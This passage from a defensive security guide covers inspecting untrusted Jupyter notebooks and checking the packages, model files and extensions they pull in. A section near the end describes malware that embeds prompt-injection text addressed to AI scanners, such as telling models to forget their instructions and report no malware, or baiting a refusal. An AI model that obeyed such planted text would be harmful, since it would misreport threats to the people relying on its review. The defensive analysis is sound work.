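which gives a $p$ of about 0.035%. *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy* puts the number of public notebooks on GitHub at 11 million, so a share that small would still amount to about 3,800 malicious notebooks. The real sample consisted of popular projects with many readers, where an attacker's code is probably less likely to survive than in a new account that nobody has looked at. The result gives some reassurance about well-known projects and very little about a notebook from a stranger.

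The study did find security problems in the software that runs notebooks. It started with 40,962 changes from 156 of the Jupyter community's own code repositories. A keyword search, a language model and then a manual check narrowed these to 62 changes related to security. Of these, 14 dealt with a weakness that lets another website make the user's browser send unwanted commands to the notebook server, and 17 with poor access control.

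Developers deliberately made the software less secure in a few changes. In one, they turned off warnings about unencrypted connections for servers with a single user, because encryption is difficult to set up on a personal computer. This is reasonable on a laptop that nobody else can reach, but dangerous if someone copies the settings to a shared server.

Jiang and colleagues also found that the number of public security-flaw reports mentioning Jupyter doubled between 2023 and 2024. Some of the increase may come from researchers paying more attention to notebooks, so the doubling doesn't show that the software became twice as dangerous.

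## Inspecting a notebook before opening or running it

Some flaws in notebook programs let a malicious file do harm as soon as it's opened, so it's safest to inspect a notebook first in a program that treats it as plain text. A person can then list what the code could do and decide whether to run it, without starting a kernel. If the notebook does something nobody has explained, that is reason enough to reject it. A notebook that passes inspection may still be unsafe, because its code may download the harmful part later.

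### The procedure

1. Save the notebook and every file that came with it, without opening any of them. Write down the web address, the account that published it and the date, and compute the notebook's SHA-256 hash. The inspection applies only to a file with that hash, so an updated version needs a new one.
2. Open a copy as plain text. Some programming editors recognise the ending `.ipynb` and switch to a notebook view, so it helps to give the copy the ending `.txt`. Turn on line wrapping, which brings back any code that sits beyond the right-hand edge.
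3. Remove the saved outputs from the copy. They often make up most of the file, and they don't show what the code does. Keep the original, because a cell can open the notebook's own file and read data stored in an output.
4. List the metadata of the notebook and of each cell, along with the names of any attachments. A kernel name, a language version and settings that collapse a cell are normal. A command, a web address or a key needs an explanation.
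5. Extract every code cell in order, including the collapsed ones.
6. List the imports, package installations, shell commands, network addresses and file paths. Add any dynamic execution, which means using a command such as `exec` or `eval` to run text as code.
7. Explain each item on the list in a sentence, or reject the notebook. "Loads the training data from the folder `data`" is an explanation. The data scientist's guess that a scrambled line was some kind of setting is not.

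This short program does most of the work in steps 1 to 5. It uses only modules that come with Python, and it handles the notebook as data, so it never runs a cell:

```python
import hashlib, json

raw = open("greeting.ipynb", "rb").read()
print("SHA-256:", hashlib.sha256(raw).hexdigest())

notebook = json.loads(raw)
print("Notebook metadata:", ascii(notebook["metadata"]))

for number, cell in enumerate(notebook["cells"], start=1):
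    print("\nCell", number, ascii(cell["cell_type"]))
    print("Metadata:", ascii(cell["metadata"]))
    print("Attachments:", ascii(list(cell.get("attachments", {}))))
    for line in "".join(cell["source"]).splitlines():
        print(ascii(line))
```

The program ignores the outputs but leaves them in the file. The `ascii` function turns unusual characters into codes, which exposes invisible characters and foreign letters that look like Latin ones. It also stops control characters in the file from changing what the terminal displays.

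If the inspection program stops with an error, the notebook has failed the inspection. *Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?* (2025) reports a study that read notebooks in a similar way and excluded any that were corrupted or not written in Python 3. That was reasonable for a study of whether notebooks run, but if a security check skipped unreadable files, an attacker could get past it with a slightly damaged notebook.

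A marimo notebook is a Python file, so inspecting it requires a different program. The inspector has to read the metadata at the top as text because it is written in comments, which tools that analyse only the code usually discard.

### A harmless notebook with an encoded greeting

Suppose `greeting.ipynb` contains a heading, a cell that draws a chart, the saved picture of that chart, and this collapsed cell:

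```python
import base64
note = "cHJpbnQoJ0dvb2QgbW9ybmluZycp"
exec(base64.b64decode(note))
```

A text search for `exec` finds the last line, but in a longer notebook it would also find the word "executive" and any comment that mentions `exec`. A syntax tree is more precise. It is an outline of a program that records which words are commands, which are names and which are only text. Python can build one without running the code:

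```python
import ast

cell = '''import base64
note = "cHJpbnQoJ0dvb2QgbW9ybmluZycp"
exec(base64.b64decode(note))'''

for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(cell)):
    if isinstance(node, (ast.Import, ast.ImportFrom, ast.Call)):
        print(node.lineno, ast.unparse(node))
```

This prints the line number of each import and each call to a function:

```
1 import base64
3 exec(base64.b64decode(note))
3 base64.b64decode(note)
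```

The cell therefore turns a string into something else and runs the result. To find out what it runs, the inspector can decode the string and print it, leaving out `exec`:

```python
import base64
print(base64.b64decode("cHJpbnQoJ0dvb2QgbW9ybmluZycp"))
```

The decoded text is `b"print('Good morning')"`, a harmless greeting. If it had contained more code, the inspector would have treated it as a new cell and gone back to step 6. This may take several rounds, because an attacker can wrap one encoded string inside another. Even when the result is harmless, the inspector might reasonably ask why anyone would encode a greeting, and reject a stranger's notebook if there is no good reason.

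### Entropy as a sign of encoded text

A scanner that looks through thousands of notebooks can't decode every string by hand, so some scanners look for strings that seem random. They usually measure this with Shannon entropy:

$$H = -\sum p \log_2 p$$

Here $p$ is the share of the string that one particular character makes up, and the sum covers every different character. In the word "eggs", half the letters are "g", a quarter are "e" and a quarter are "s", so

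$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times 2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times 2 = 1.5 \text{ bits per character}$$

A string that repeats one character scores 0. Base64 uses 64 different characters, so a base64 string can score at most $\log_2 64 = 6$. It gets close to 6 only if it is long and uses all 64 characters about equally often.

Saved pictures cause false alarms in scanners that search for random-looking text. Jupyter stores a PNG file as thousands of base64 characters, which look random because PNG compression removes most of the patterns in the data. A scanner that flags every string of 20 or more characters with entropy above 4.5 bits per character will flag nearly every saved chart. Removing the outputs before scanning prevents these alarms, except those caused by pictures attached to text cells.

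In the example, the same scanner would flag the chart and miss the encoded greeting. The greeting has only 28 characters, several of which repeat, and its entropy score is 4.16. "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" scores 4.43, so any threshold low enough to flag the greeting would also flag that sentence. A long encoded script would normally score higher than either, so entropy is more useful for finding large payloads than small ones.

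Hexadecimal, another common way to write data as text, uses only 16 characters, so it can never score above 4 and a scanner needs a separate threshold for it. An attacker who knows the thresholds can pick an encoding that stays below them.

### What a split or downloaded string would hide

Whoever wrote the greeting notebook could have put the first 12 characters of the string in one cell and the other 16 in another, and joined them later. The two pieces score 3.42 and 3.58, and both are too short for the scanner's 20-character rule. The syntax tree still shows the call to `exec`, but the inspector has to work out which pieces the code joins, and in what order, before decoding them.

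If the cell downloads the string instead, the file contains nothing to decode, and whoever controls the address can change the string after the inspection. A careful inspector would either reject the notebook or download the string, inspect it, and change the notebook to use the saved copy.

| Check | String in one piece | String split between cells | String downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | Finds `exec` and `base64` | Finds `exec` and `base64` | Finds `exec` and usually the address |
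| Entropy above 4.5, outputs removed | Finds nothing | Finds nothing | Finds nothing |
| Syntax tree | Shows that decoded text runs | Shows that joined and decoded text runs | Shows that downloaded text runs |
| Search for passwords and keys | Finds nothing | Finds nothing | Finds nothing |
| Language model | May decode the greeting | May join the pieces and decode them | Can't know what the server will send |

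Text search and syntax trees work best together. A text search covers the whole file, including comments and metadata, but it misses an address that the code assembles from parts. The syntax tree shows the call that uses the address, however the address is written. But Python can't build a tree from a cell that contains a line starting with `!` or `%`, so the inspector has to list those lines separately. A cell that begins with `%%bash` contains only shell commands after that line.

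Code can also avoid the word `exec` by building the function's name from pieces and then looking it up. The lookup would appear in the tree, but someone who only searched the tree for `exec` would miss it. Step 7 therefore requires an explanation of everything on the list instead of a search for known bad words.

### Notebook scanners and whether developers maintain them

Protect AI's *NB Defense* is a free scanner that checks notebooks for passwords and keys, personal information, packages with known flaws, and software licences. These checks mostly protect an author who is about to publish a notebook. None of them is designed to detect malicious behaviour, so a clean result is weak evidence that a stranger's notebook is safe. A key found in the notebook can still be a sign of data theft, because the attacker may have included the key to the account that receives the stolen data.

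When Protect AI launched the tool, it argued that existing code scanners don't work on notebooks because they can't handle the mix of code, formatted text and shell commands. The company had a product to promote, but the problem is real. Extracting the code cells first solves much of it, because an ordinary Python scanner can then read them.

NVIDIA's tool jupysec instead compares the settings of a Jupyter installation with nearly 100 rules. NVIDIA says it can find, for example, a server that accepts connections from other computers. If someone has already opened a suspicious notebook, jupysec could help them check whether any settings have changed, but NVIDIA says it can't distinguish a legitimate change from a malicious one.

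Some tools that seem suitable for inspecting a notebook also run its code. *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook* (2025) describes `nbval`, which finds errors by executing each cell and comparing the result with the saved output. This is useful for testing your own notebook, but it is unsafe for inspecting a stranger's because it would run any malicious code in the cells.

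The basic tools are well maintained. The `json` and `ast` modules are part of Python itself, and the tracking site ecosyste.ms shows that developers updated `nbformat`, Jupyter's own library for reading notebook files, in April 2026. NB Defense appears to be less active. Protect AI built its newest release, 1.0.5, with Python 3.8, which stopped receiving security fixes in October 2024. An old scanner may still find keys in a familiar format, but its list of known flaws won't include those discovered since its last update.

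A new version of a notebook takes less work to inspect if the old version passed. Jiang and colleagues extracted the code cells from both versions of each notebook they studied, built syntax trees from them and compared the trees. This method ignores changes to saved pictures and numbers. An inspector who uses it should compare the metadata separately, because the trees don't include it.

### Conversion tools can be unsafe too

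Many people convert a notebook to PDF or HTML to read it without running it. They usually use nbconvert, which is part of the Jupyter project. On Windows, converting a notebook to PDF could run an attacker's program.

The problem arose when the notebook's saved outputs included an SVG drawing. To put the drawing into a PDF, nbconvert used a separate program called Inkscape, which it looked for by name. On a standard Windows computer, the search included the user's current folder, so an attacker could place a file called `inkscape.bat` next to the notebook, and nbconvert would run it with the user's permissions.

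The notebook itself could contain nothing malicious, so even a perfect inspection of its cells would not have revealed the danger. The only sign was the strange file next to it, which is one reason to check every file that comes with a notebook.

Yohann Sillam of the security firm Imperva found the flaw. According to Security Boulevard's *Code Execution in Jupyter Notebook Exports*, Sillam reported it on 8 June 2025 and the Jupyter team reproduced it four days later, but then stopped answering. Imperva published the details in December, before there was a fix. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53000* (2025) rates the flaw 8.5 out of 10 and now lists version 7.17.0 as the fix. In December 2025 the entry noted a public demonstration but no attacks.

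Version 7.17.0 isn't recent enough, because it has two other flaws that became public in April 2026. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-39377* (2026) describes how a notebook attachment with a specially written file name could make nbconvert write a file outside the intended folder. The attacker controlled the file's location and type. MITRE's *CVE-2026-39378* (2026) covers a flaw that let a notebook copy private files from the user's computer into the finished HTML page. It worked only if the user had turned on an option for embedding images. The attacker would also need access to the page, for example because the user published it.

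Version 7.17.1 of nbconvert fixes both, and ecosyste.ms shows further work on the project in May 2026. People who installed nbconvert through their operating system should check the version number. In mid-May, Ubuntu had not yet evaluated the copy in its 26.04 release.

None of these flaws affects someone who reads the notebook in a plain text editor. If a converted copy is necessary, it's safer to remove the outputs and attachments first, then convert the notebook in a folder that contains nothing else.

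### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company scans 10,000 notebooks, of which five are malicious. Its scanner detects 95% of malicious notebooks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. On average, it will correctly flag $5 \times 0.95 = 4.75$ notebooks and wrongly flag $9{,}995 \times 0.01 \approx 100$, so fewer than five of about 105 alerts will be real.

The scanner is fairly accurate, but harmless notebooks outnumber malicious ones by almost 2,000 to one, so a small error rate among them produces most of the alerts. If $m$ is the share of notebooks that are malicious, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, the chance that an alert is real is

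$$\frac{dm}{dm + f(1-m)}$$

In this example, an alert has a 4.5% chance of being real. If the company scanned only notebooks from new and unknown accounts, and 1% of those were malicious, the chance would be 49%. It therefore makes sense to record a notebook's source before looking at its code, and to take an alert more seriously when the notebook comes from a stranger than when it comes from a colleague.

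A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first and the company runs it only on the 105 flagged notebooks. The result depends on whether the two checks make their mistakes independently:

| Second check | Real alerts left | False alerts left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75 | 100 | 4.5% |
| Makes independent mistakes | 4.5 | 1 | 82% |
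| Repeats half of the first check's false alarms | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |

Two scanners that both measure entropy would belong in the last row, or do even worse, because the same saved picture would set off both. An entropy scanner works better when combined with a check of the publisher's account, because a harmless notebook with many charts is no more likely than any other to come from a three-week-old account.

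The second check also reduces the share of malicious notebooks that the company catches, from 95% to about 90%. It looks only at notebooks that the first check flagged, so it can't find any that the first one missed, and it wrongly clears a few malicious ones. The company could instead investigate any notebook that either check flags. If the checks were independent, this would catch 99.75% of the malicious notebooks, but it would also produce about 200 false alarms.

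*One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports on a detector that examined 91,949 Python packages from PyPI over 37 days. Tuned to a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector found about 2.5 malicious packages a day and raised two false alarms a day, so more than half of its alerts were real. The low false alarm rate explains most of the difference from the invented example.

In a second trial, the same detector monitored 1,596 packages used by a large software company, this time with a false alarm rate of 10%. Because there were far fewer packages, it raised only 1.24 false alarms a day. A small team can therefore use a more sensitive scanner than is practical for a public website, and one person with a single notebook can investigate everything.

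### Review by a language model

A language model can explain unfamiliar code and flag a cell that does something its description doesn't mention. The evidence on how well models detect malicious code is mixed. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with different prompts and settings. The models usually caught at least half of the malicious packages, but in 51% of the configurations, more than half of the alarms were false.

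Small changes to the prompt or settings had large effects. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt made most of the models much worse. One model's score on the same files went from the lowest possible to the highest when the researchers changed only the setting that controls how random its answers are. A company that wants to use a model to inspect notebooks should therefore test the exact prompt and settings it plans to use.

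The best model in the study, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, made no mistakes in most of its configurations, but the test used only 93 harmless files and 10 malicious ones, too few to measure its error rate precisely. A model that wrongly flags 3.2% of harmless files would have about a 1 in 20 chance of flagging none of the 93, yet it would raise about 320 false alarms in 10,000 harmless notebooks. Newer models may do better, since GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and most of the other models tested were small open ones.

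The models were worse at identifying what made a package malicious. In a larger test on 370 malicious packages, they failed to point out encoded code about 70% of the time it was present. They overlooked decoys, harmless features that disguise a package's purpose, 88% of the time. Ryan and colleagues recommend using models to choose which packages a person should examine, but not relying on the models' descriptions of what a package does.

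Adding a second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI agents can take over code inspection from people, but concedes that a model may miss the kinds of flaws that models in its family tend to write. It suggests requiring several different models to agree. It also notes that a model may approve code without mentioning any doubts, whereas a human reviewer would usually say they were unsure.

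### Code that gives instructions to the scanner

A model that reads a malicious file also reads any message the attacker has left in it. In June 2025, someone in the Netherlands uploaded a Windows program called Skynet to VirusTotal. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a message inside it with instructions for AI models to forget their earlier instructions, act as a calculator and reply that they had detected no malware. Check Point tried the message on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored it and continued the analysis.

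MITRE lists this as incident CS0043, although it has no known victim and the program seems unfinished. The program looked for a private login key and other files, but printed them on the screen without sending them to anyone. The one clumsy message shows that someone had the idea, but its failure against two models is not evidence that models can resist better attempts.

Later attempts have had some success. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, examined 84 malware samples that Cisco's security group Talos had collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The most effective techniques swayed the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. If they succeeded at the same rate against a scanner that normally detects 95% of malicious notebooks, its detection rate would fall to about 62%.

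Check Point thought Skynet was the first attempt of this kind, but Fetterman traces the method to an earlier script called FRUITSHELL. A comment at the top of FRUITSHELL claimed that the script only generated prime numbers. Within 15 months, at least four other attackers had copied the comment word for word into nine scripts. Adding such a comment takes almost no effort, so attackers have little reason to leave it out even if it seldom works.

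Other messages are meant to stop the analysis altogether. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) reports that a Russia-aligned group attacking a target in Ukraine began a script with a request that AI models normally refuse, apparently hoping that the scanner would refuse to continue before it reached the malicious code. Another attacker filled the start of a package with tens of thousands of copies of one phrase, to use up the amount of text a model can read at once. ESET doesn't say whether either trick worked. A company can protect itself by counting a refusal, a timeout or an incomplete answer as a failed inspection.

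Fetterman points out that these messages have to be in plain text for the model to read them, so defenders can always find them. A search for phrases addressed to an AI system is therefore worth adding to step 6. Any match is strong evidence that a notebook is malicious, because ordinary code doesn't need instructions about what a scanner should conclude. The search also has to cover decoded strings, since a model that decodes a string will read its contents. It may still miss messages with unusual wording.

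Fetterman's main advice is to build scanners that treat text in a file as evidence and never as an instruction. Models can't yet do this reliably, so the reviewing model needs the same limits as an agent that reads the open web, and it can also work without internet access. Its answer can add a warning but shouldn't cancel one from another check. It also helps to give the model the list from step 6 and ask it to explain each item, instead of asking whether the notebook is safe, because a person can check explanations against the code line by line but can't do that with a one-word verdict.

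## Checking the packages, model files and extensions that a notebook installs

A notebook can pass a careful inspection and still deliver malware, because a single line can run code that isn't in the file. Suppose the data scientist's next notebook has no scrambled text or strange metadata, but it installs a list of packages, imports one and loads a trained model. Each of these steps may run code written by strangers, with the same permissions as the notebook. The list may not name every package that gets installed, since packages can require other packages, which is how ChocoPoC reached its victims.

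### Installing, importing and loading

Python packages come in two main forms. A source distribution contains instructions for building the package, which the installer may run. A wheel is a ready-built archive that the installer normally only unpacks. Cisco Talos warns that malicious packages can run their payloads during installation, without further action by the victim. Telling pip, Python's standard installer, to accept only wheels removes most of this risk, though some packages are available only as source distributions.

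Code in a wheel can still run when a program imports the package. Upwind's *Newly Discovered durabletask Malware Targeted Kubernetes, Cloud Secrets, and CI/CD Infrastructure* describes three consecutive malicious releases of `durabletask`, a Microsoft package for the Azure cloud. Importing any of them downloaded and ran a program that stole cloud credentials.

Some malware runs every time Python starts, even in projects that never import the package. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* reports a credential stealer of this kind that looked for Azure and GitHub secrets. One way to do this is with a `.pth` file. Python reads these files at startup to learn which extra folders to search for packages, but it also runs any line in them that begins with `import`. (Many PyTorch models have the same file ending, which is a coincidence.)

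Loading a model file can also run code if the file's format allows it. The harmful instructions can then be in the model file even if the library that loads it is genuine.

### The PyTorch attack of December 2022

PyTorch publishes stable versions and nightly builds, which contain the latest unfinished work. In December 2022, the nightly builds for Linux required a component called `torchtriton`, which PyTorch kept on its own package index and not on PyPI. Someone outside PyTorch registered the unused name on PyPI, and from 25 to 30 December, people who installed a nightly build on Linux with pip got that person's package instead.

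The users had typed the right name and followed PyTorch's instructions, but PyTorch (2022) explained that PyPI took precedence over its own index. More generally, pip pools the packages from all the indexes it searches and prefers the highest version number, so a stranger can get their package installed by uploading it under the same name with a higher version number. Security researchers call this dependency confusion.

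The stranger's package was a copy of the real component with an extra program inside. This program took the user's name, the computer's name, the current folder, environment variables, Git settings, the lists of accounts and known machines, SSH keys (used to log in to other computers) and up to 1,000 files from the home directory. It sent everything to the attacker's domain in encrypted DNS queries. It skipped files of 99,999 bytes or more, so it could take keys, scripts and small notebooks but hardly any trained models.

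The program ran only when code imported the `triton` package, which PyTorch didn't do by default, so some people who installed the package may have had no data stolen. PyTorch's stable versions were unaffected.

PyTorch learned of the attack on the afternoon of 30 December. It withdrew the affected nightly builds, renamed the component `pytorch-triton` and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent the same attack from happening again. Wiz (2022) reports that the package's creator denied malicious intent and said they had deleted the data. Victims had no way to check this, so they still needed to replace their keys.

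PyPI has since become harder to abuse in other ways. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), PyPI has required a second login factor for publishing since the start of 2024. That year it also added a button for reporting malware, and it can now quarantine a package automatically when trusted reporters flag it. The second factor would not have stopped `torchtriton`, because the uploader didn't need to break into anyone's account. Faster quarantine would have helped, since the package was available for about five days.

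None of these changes removes the name collision. The same attack can still work against a company that keeps private packages on its own index, tells pip to search PyPI as well, and leaves those packages' names unregistered on PyPI.

### When the name leads to the wrong publisher

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In exercise CS0022, researchers at Vulcan Cyber and Lasso Security showed how an attacker could use this. According to MITRE, the attacker finds a name that a model has invented and publishes a malicious package under it. Other users of the same model, or a similar one, may get the same recommendation. If they install the package, the successful installation seems to confirm that the model was right.

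A demonstration with code editors suggests that many people would install such a package. Koi's *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk* found that Cursor, Windsurf and Antigravity recommended extensions whose names nobody had registered on Open VSX, a public marketplace for editor extensions. Koi registered the names before an attacker could. Its placeholder for a PostgreSQL database extension had no icon and was labelled as a placeholder, but still got more than 500 installs.

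Other attackers imitate the name of a real package or extension. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency team, examined `aiohappyeyeball`, whose name is missing the final "s" of the genuine package `aiohappyeyeballs`. Comparing the two packages file by file revealed the added lines that loaded the hidden code. In June 2026, Pluto Security (2026) described copies of extensions on Open VSX with names related to Claude, Gemini and Google Colab. Many linked to the real project's repository, although an unrelated account had published them.

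The package `postmark-mcp` came from a publisher with no connection to the email service Postmark, who gained users' trust by first uploading working versions of Postmark's tool for AI agents. Once the package had passed 1,000 downloads a week, the publisher released a version that secretly copied every email to an outside address (CS0053). A review of the first version would have found no problem with the code, only that the publisher was not Postmark.

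The model behind a name can also change. Applications often refer to a model on Hugging Face by its author and title. If the author deletes the account, someone else may be able to register the same author name and upload a different model under the old title. Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this in exercise CS0065. Its replacement models gave it control of the environments where Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry ran them. Unit 42 also found example notebooks containing names that could be reused this way, so a tutorial that was safe when it was written may no longer be safe.

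In an earlier exercise (CS0027), a researcher set up Hugging Face pages that impersonated companies. Employees thought the pages were official, asked to join and uploaded private models. The researcher could then read the models or replace them with malicious versions.

### When the real project publishes malware

In 2026 attackers hijacked releases of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to many language models, and of `telnyx`, a package for a communications service. They had obtained a publishing token through Trivy, a security scanner. According to PyPI, their malware ran on installation. It collected credentials, which can let attackers hijack other packages.

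PyPI's figures show how little time defenders have. The first report about LiteLLM arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI quarantined the release 1 hour and 12 minutes later. In those two and a half hours, users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. Normally they install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, or roughly 258,000 times in 152 minutes, so

$$\frac{119{,}000}{258{,}000} \approx 46\%$$

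of installations took whatever version was newest. These are downloads, not victims, and an automated system that rebuilds its software many times a day counts each time. `telnyx` stayed available longer, for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

Attackers continued to hijack AI-related packages later in the year. *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026) describes malicious releases of MemOS, which gives language models long-term memory. *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that attackers used a key nobody had revoked to steal GitHub tokens and publish another malicious release on PyPI.

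After the LiteLLM attack, PyPI recommended Trusted Publishing, which replaces long-lived tokens with ones that expire quickly. It can also attach an attestation, a signed record of where a release came from. This is an improvement, but Endor Labs' *pyxcp 0.31.1 Malware* describes an attacker who got around it with access to the GitHub account of the maintainer of `pyxcp`, a library for car engineers. The project published a release whenever anyone with access changed its main code, without requiring a second person's approval. The malicious release therefore had a valid attestation, which correctly showed that it came from the project's own system. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* reports another malicious release with valid proof of origin.

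### The fake Claude Code extension

On 29 October 2026, people who installed or updated Anthropic's Claude Code extension through the editor Cursor could get a malicious copy, even though the name, publisher and marketplace were all correct. Cursor said the attacker had put the copies directly on the cache from which the marketplace served its files (quoted in Rojas, 2026, *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*). According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the attack began with an access key that Cursor had issued to another company, Fireworks, which had exposed it.

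The copy was available for about 11 hours and affected at most 5,000 users, according to Cursor's *Security notice*. It sent the attacker details of the computer, including the names of environment variables. It also authorized the attacker's SSH key for login, then tried to turn on remote login and open a connection for the attacker to use. Because of mistakes in the code, the login step failed unless the user had started Cursor as an administrator. Removing the extension might not have been enough, because it installed separate scripts that kept running.

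An extension runs inside a program that often has access to source code, keys and a terminal. For security purposes, it is another package, even though a data scientist may think of it as part of the editor.

### Packages that stay dormant during a test

The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (2026) describes a campaign that the security firm Island calls DevGating. Since 25 September 2026, its operator has published eight packages in four waves. They don't imitate known packages. Each visible package is a small utility, such as a mail reader, and the latest one does its advertised job.

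In the latest wave, the `mailreader` package contains an encrypted payload disguised as a configuration file. A second package, `confext`, from a different account, contains the code that loads the payload. A scanner that examines either package alone can analyze only half of the attack.

The payload also stays encrypted until the program has loaded a particular part of `requests`, a widely used package for fetching web pages, because the malware derives the decryption key from that part's name. The payload therefore stays hidden from a scanner that imports only `mailreader`, but runs in a real project that imports `requests` first. The malware then writes a `.pth` file, which keeps running after the user uninstalls the package, and fetches more code that the attacker can change at any time.

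### Why loading a model can run code

Python programs often save objects in a format called pickle, which many PyTorch model files also use. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object. Some objects need a function to rebuild them, so the format lets a file name a function and the values to give it. The loader then calls that function. This harmless example creates a pickle that prints a greeting when Python loads it:

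```python
import pickle

class Greeting:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (print, ("Hello from the file",))

data = pickle.dumps(Greeting())
pickle.loads(data)
```

The last line only loads some data, but the greeting appears because the data contains an instruction to call `print`. A malicious file would name a more dangerous function. Python's `pickletools` module can list a pickle's instructions without running them. Many legitimate models also call functions while loading, so a call isn't proof of an attack, but a model file shouldn't call a function that runs commands or opens a network connection.

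In February 2025, researchers at ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face (CS0031). Loading either one opened a reverse shell. According to MITRE, the attacker seems to have damaged the pickle files on purpose. Python follows a pickle's instructions in order, so the payload ran before Python reached the damage and stopped with an error. Hugging Face's scanner, Picklescan, needed to read a whole file to check it, and it didn't flag either model.

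Hugging Face removed the models and changed Picklescan to catch this method. MITRE warns that other malicious pickles may still get through. Even a scanner that rejects every unreadable file, as a notebook inspection should, has to predict what a pickle's instructions will do. Using a format without such instructions is simpler.

### The checks, in order

A few checks would have stopped most of these attacks, but no single check covers them all. In the table, "earlier pin" means the user had recorded the exact version and hash of a good file before the attack.

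| Case | Confirm the name | Earlier pin | Fixed source | Three-day delay | Weights-only format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `torchtriton` | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | – |
| Name invented by a model | Yes | No | No | If found in time | – |
| `postmark-mcp` | Yes | Yes | No | If found in time | – |
| LiteLLM and `telnyx` | No | Yes | No | Yes | – |
| Fake Claude Code extension | No | Yes | No | Yes | – |
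| DevGating packages | No | No | No | Doubtful | – |
| Reclaimed model name | No | Yes | No | If found in time | Stops hidden code |
| Damaged pickle models | No | No | No | If found in time | Yes |

**Confirming the name.** Users can copy a package's name from the publisher's own site or documentation, which is also the place to start when looking for a download page. A language model's recommendation or the package's own description isn't enough, because an attacker can influence both. Postmark's customers could have discovered this way that `postmark-mcp` wasn't Postmark's. This check doesn't help with DevGating, whose packages were what their names suggested but also contained malware.

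**Pin the version and the hash.** A version number alone may not identify a single file, because a release can contain several files and its publisher may add more later. SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks* (2026) reports that PyPI now refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old, so that someone with a stolen token can't add malware to an old, trusted release. PyPI knew of no attack that had used this method. A hash gives the same protection from the first day. An entry in a requirements file looks like this, with the real 64-character hash in place of the words:

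```
example-package==1.4.2 \
    --hash=sha256:the-hash-goes-here
```

This command then refuses any package without a matching hash, including packages that other packages require, and accepts only wheels:

```
python -m pip install --require-hashes --only-binary :all: -r requirements.txt
```

Tools such as `uv lock` and `pip-compile --generate-hashes` can write the whole list of package versions and hashes. `pip freeze` isn't a substitute, according to PyPI, because it records versions without hashes. Pinning a Hugging Face model to an exact revision, as well as a name, protects against someone reclaiming the account and reusing the model's name, because the new model won't have the old revision.

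Pinning a package also preserves any malware or flaws in it. Suppose a colleague of the data scientist had created the list during the two and a half hours when LiteLLM was malicious. The list would contain the malicious file's hash, so the file would pass the hash check in every later installation. PyPI's quarantine would block new downloads, but the company's own cache or a saved copy of the environment could keep supplying the malware. Similarly, a notebook pinned to an old version of marimo keeps the flaws that version 0.23.15 fixed.

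In pip, `--extra-index-url` adds an index to the ones it searches, while `--index-url` replaces the default. The first option is convenient, but it can let a false package on one index be installed instead of the real package with the same name on another, as happened with PyTorch's `torchtriton`. A company can avoid this by running one index that holds both its private packages and approved copies of public ones. Checking hashes also helps, because the false `torchtriton` could not have matched the hash of the real one.

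**Wait before adopting a new release.** PyPI suggests three days, which is about 28 times as long as the malicious LiteLLM release was available. The installer uv accepts this setting in a project's configuration file:

```toml
[tool.uv]
exclude-newer = "P3D"
```

PyPI said that pip would get a similar setting in version 26.1. According to SC Media, GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, now waits three days by default. Users can also delay updates to editor extensions by turning off automatic updates. Doing this and waiting until the next day to update would have protected existing users of the Claude Code extension.

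Security firms examine new packages themselves, so they can find malware even if everyone else waits before installing. Endor Labs flagged the malicious `pyxcp` release five minutes after its upload. Waiting may still reduce the number of reports from concerned users, 13 of which helped PyPI to act against LiteLLM. A delay is also less useful against malware that scanners struggle to recognise. The first DevGating packages appeared about ten weeks before the public report, and a three-day delay would have cut the `torchtriton` attack from about five days to two.

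Waiting can also leave a known flaw unpatched. PyPI notes that Dependabot and Renovate, a similar tool, skip the delay for security fixes by default. Someone who installs packages by hand has to make that exception themselves after checking that the project has announced the fix. People who need nightly builds can't wait three days for each one, so they depend more on a fixed source and on keeping credentials away from the code.

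**Scan everything that will run together.** First download the packages without installing them, again accepting only wheels, because even downloading a source distribution with pip can run its build instructions. A wheel is a ZIP archive, so its contents are easy to list:

```
python -m zipfile -l example_package-1.4.2-py3-none-any.whl
```

`.pth` files, compiled programs in packages that shouldn't need them, and configuration files that aren't readable text all need an explanation, though a few legitimate packages include `.pth` files.

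The scan should cover every package, including those that other packages require. A test may catch malware like DevGating only if it imports the packages in a sandbox, in the same order as the real project. Marketplaces also run scans, but these aren't enough on their own. Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) announced automatic scans of extensions at publication, but the copied extensions that Pluto Security found appeared on Open VSX the following year. Scanning at publication can't catch a file that an attacker swaps afterwards, as happened at Cursor.

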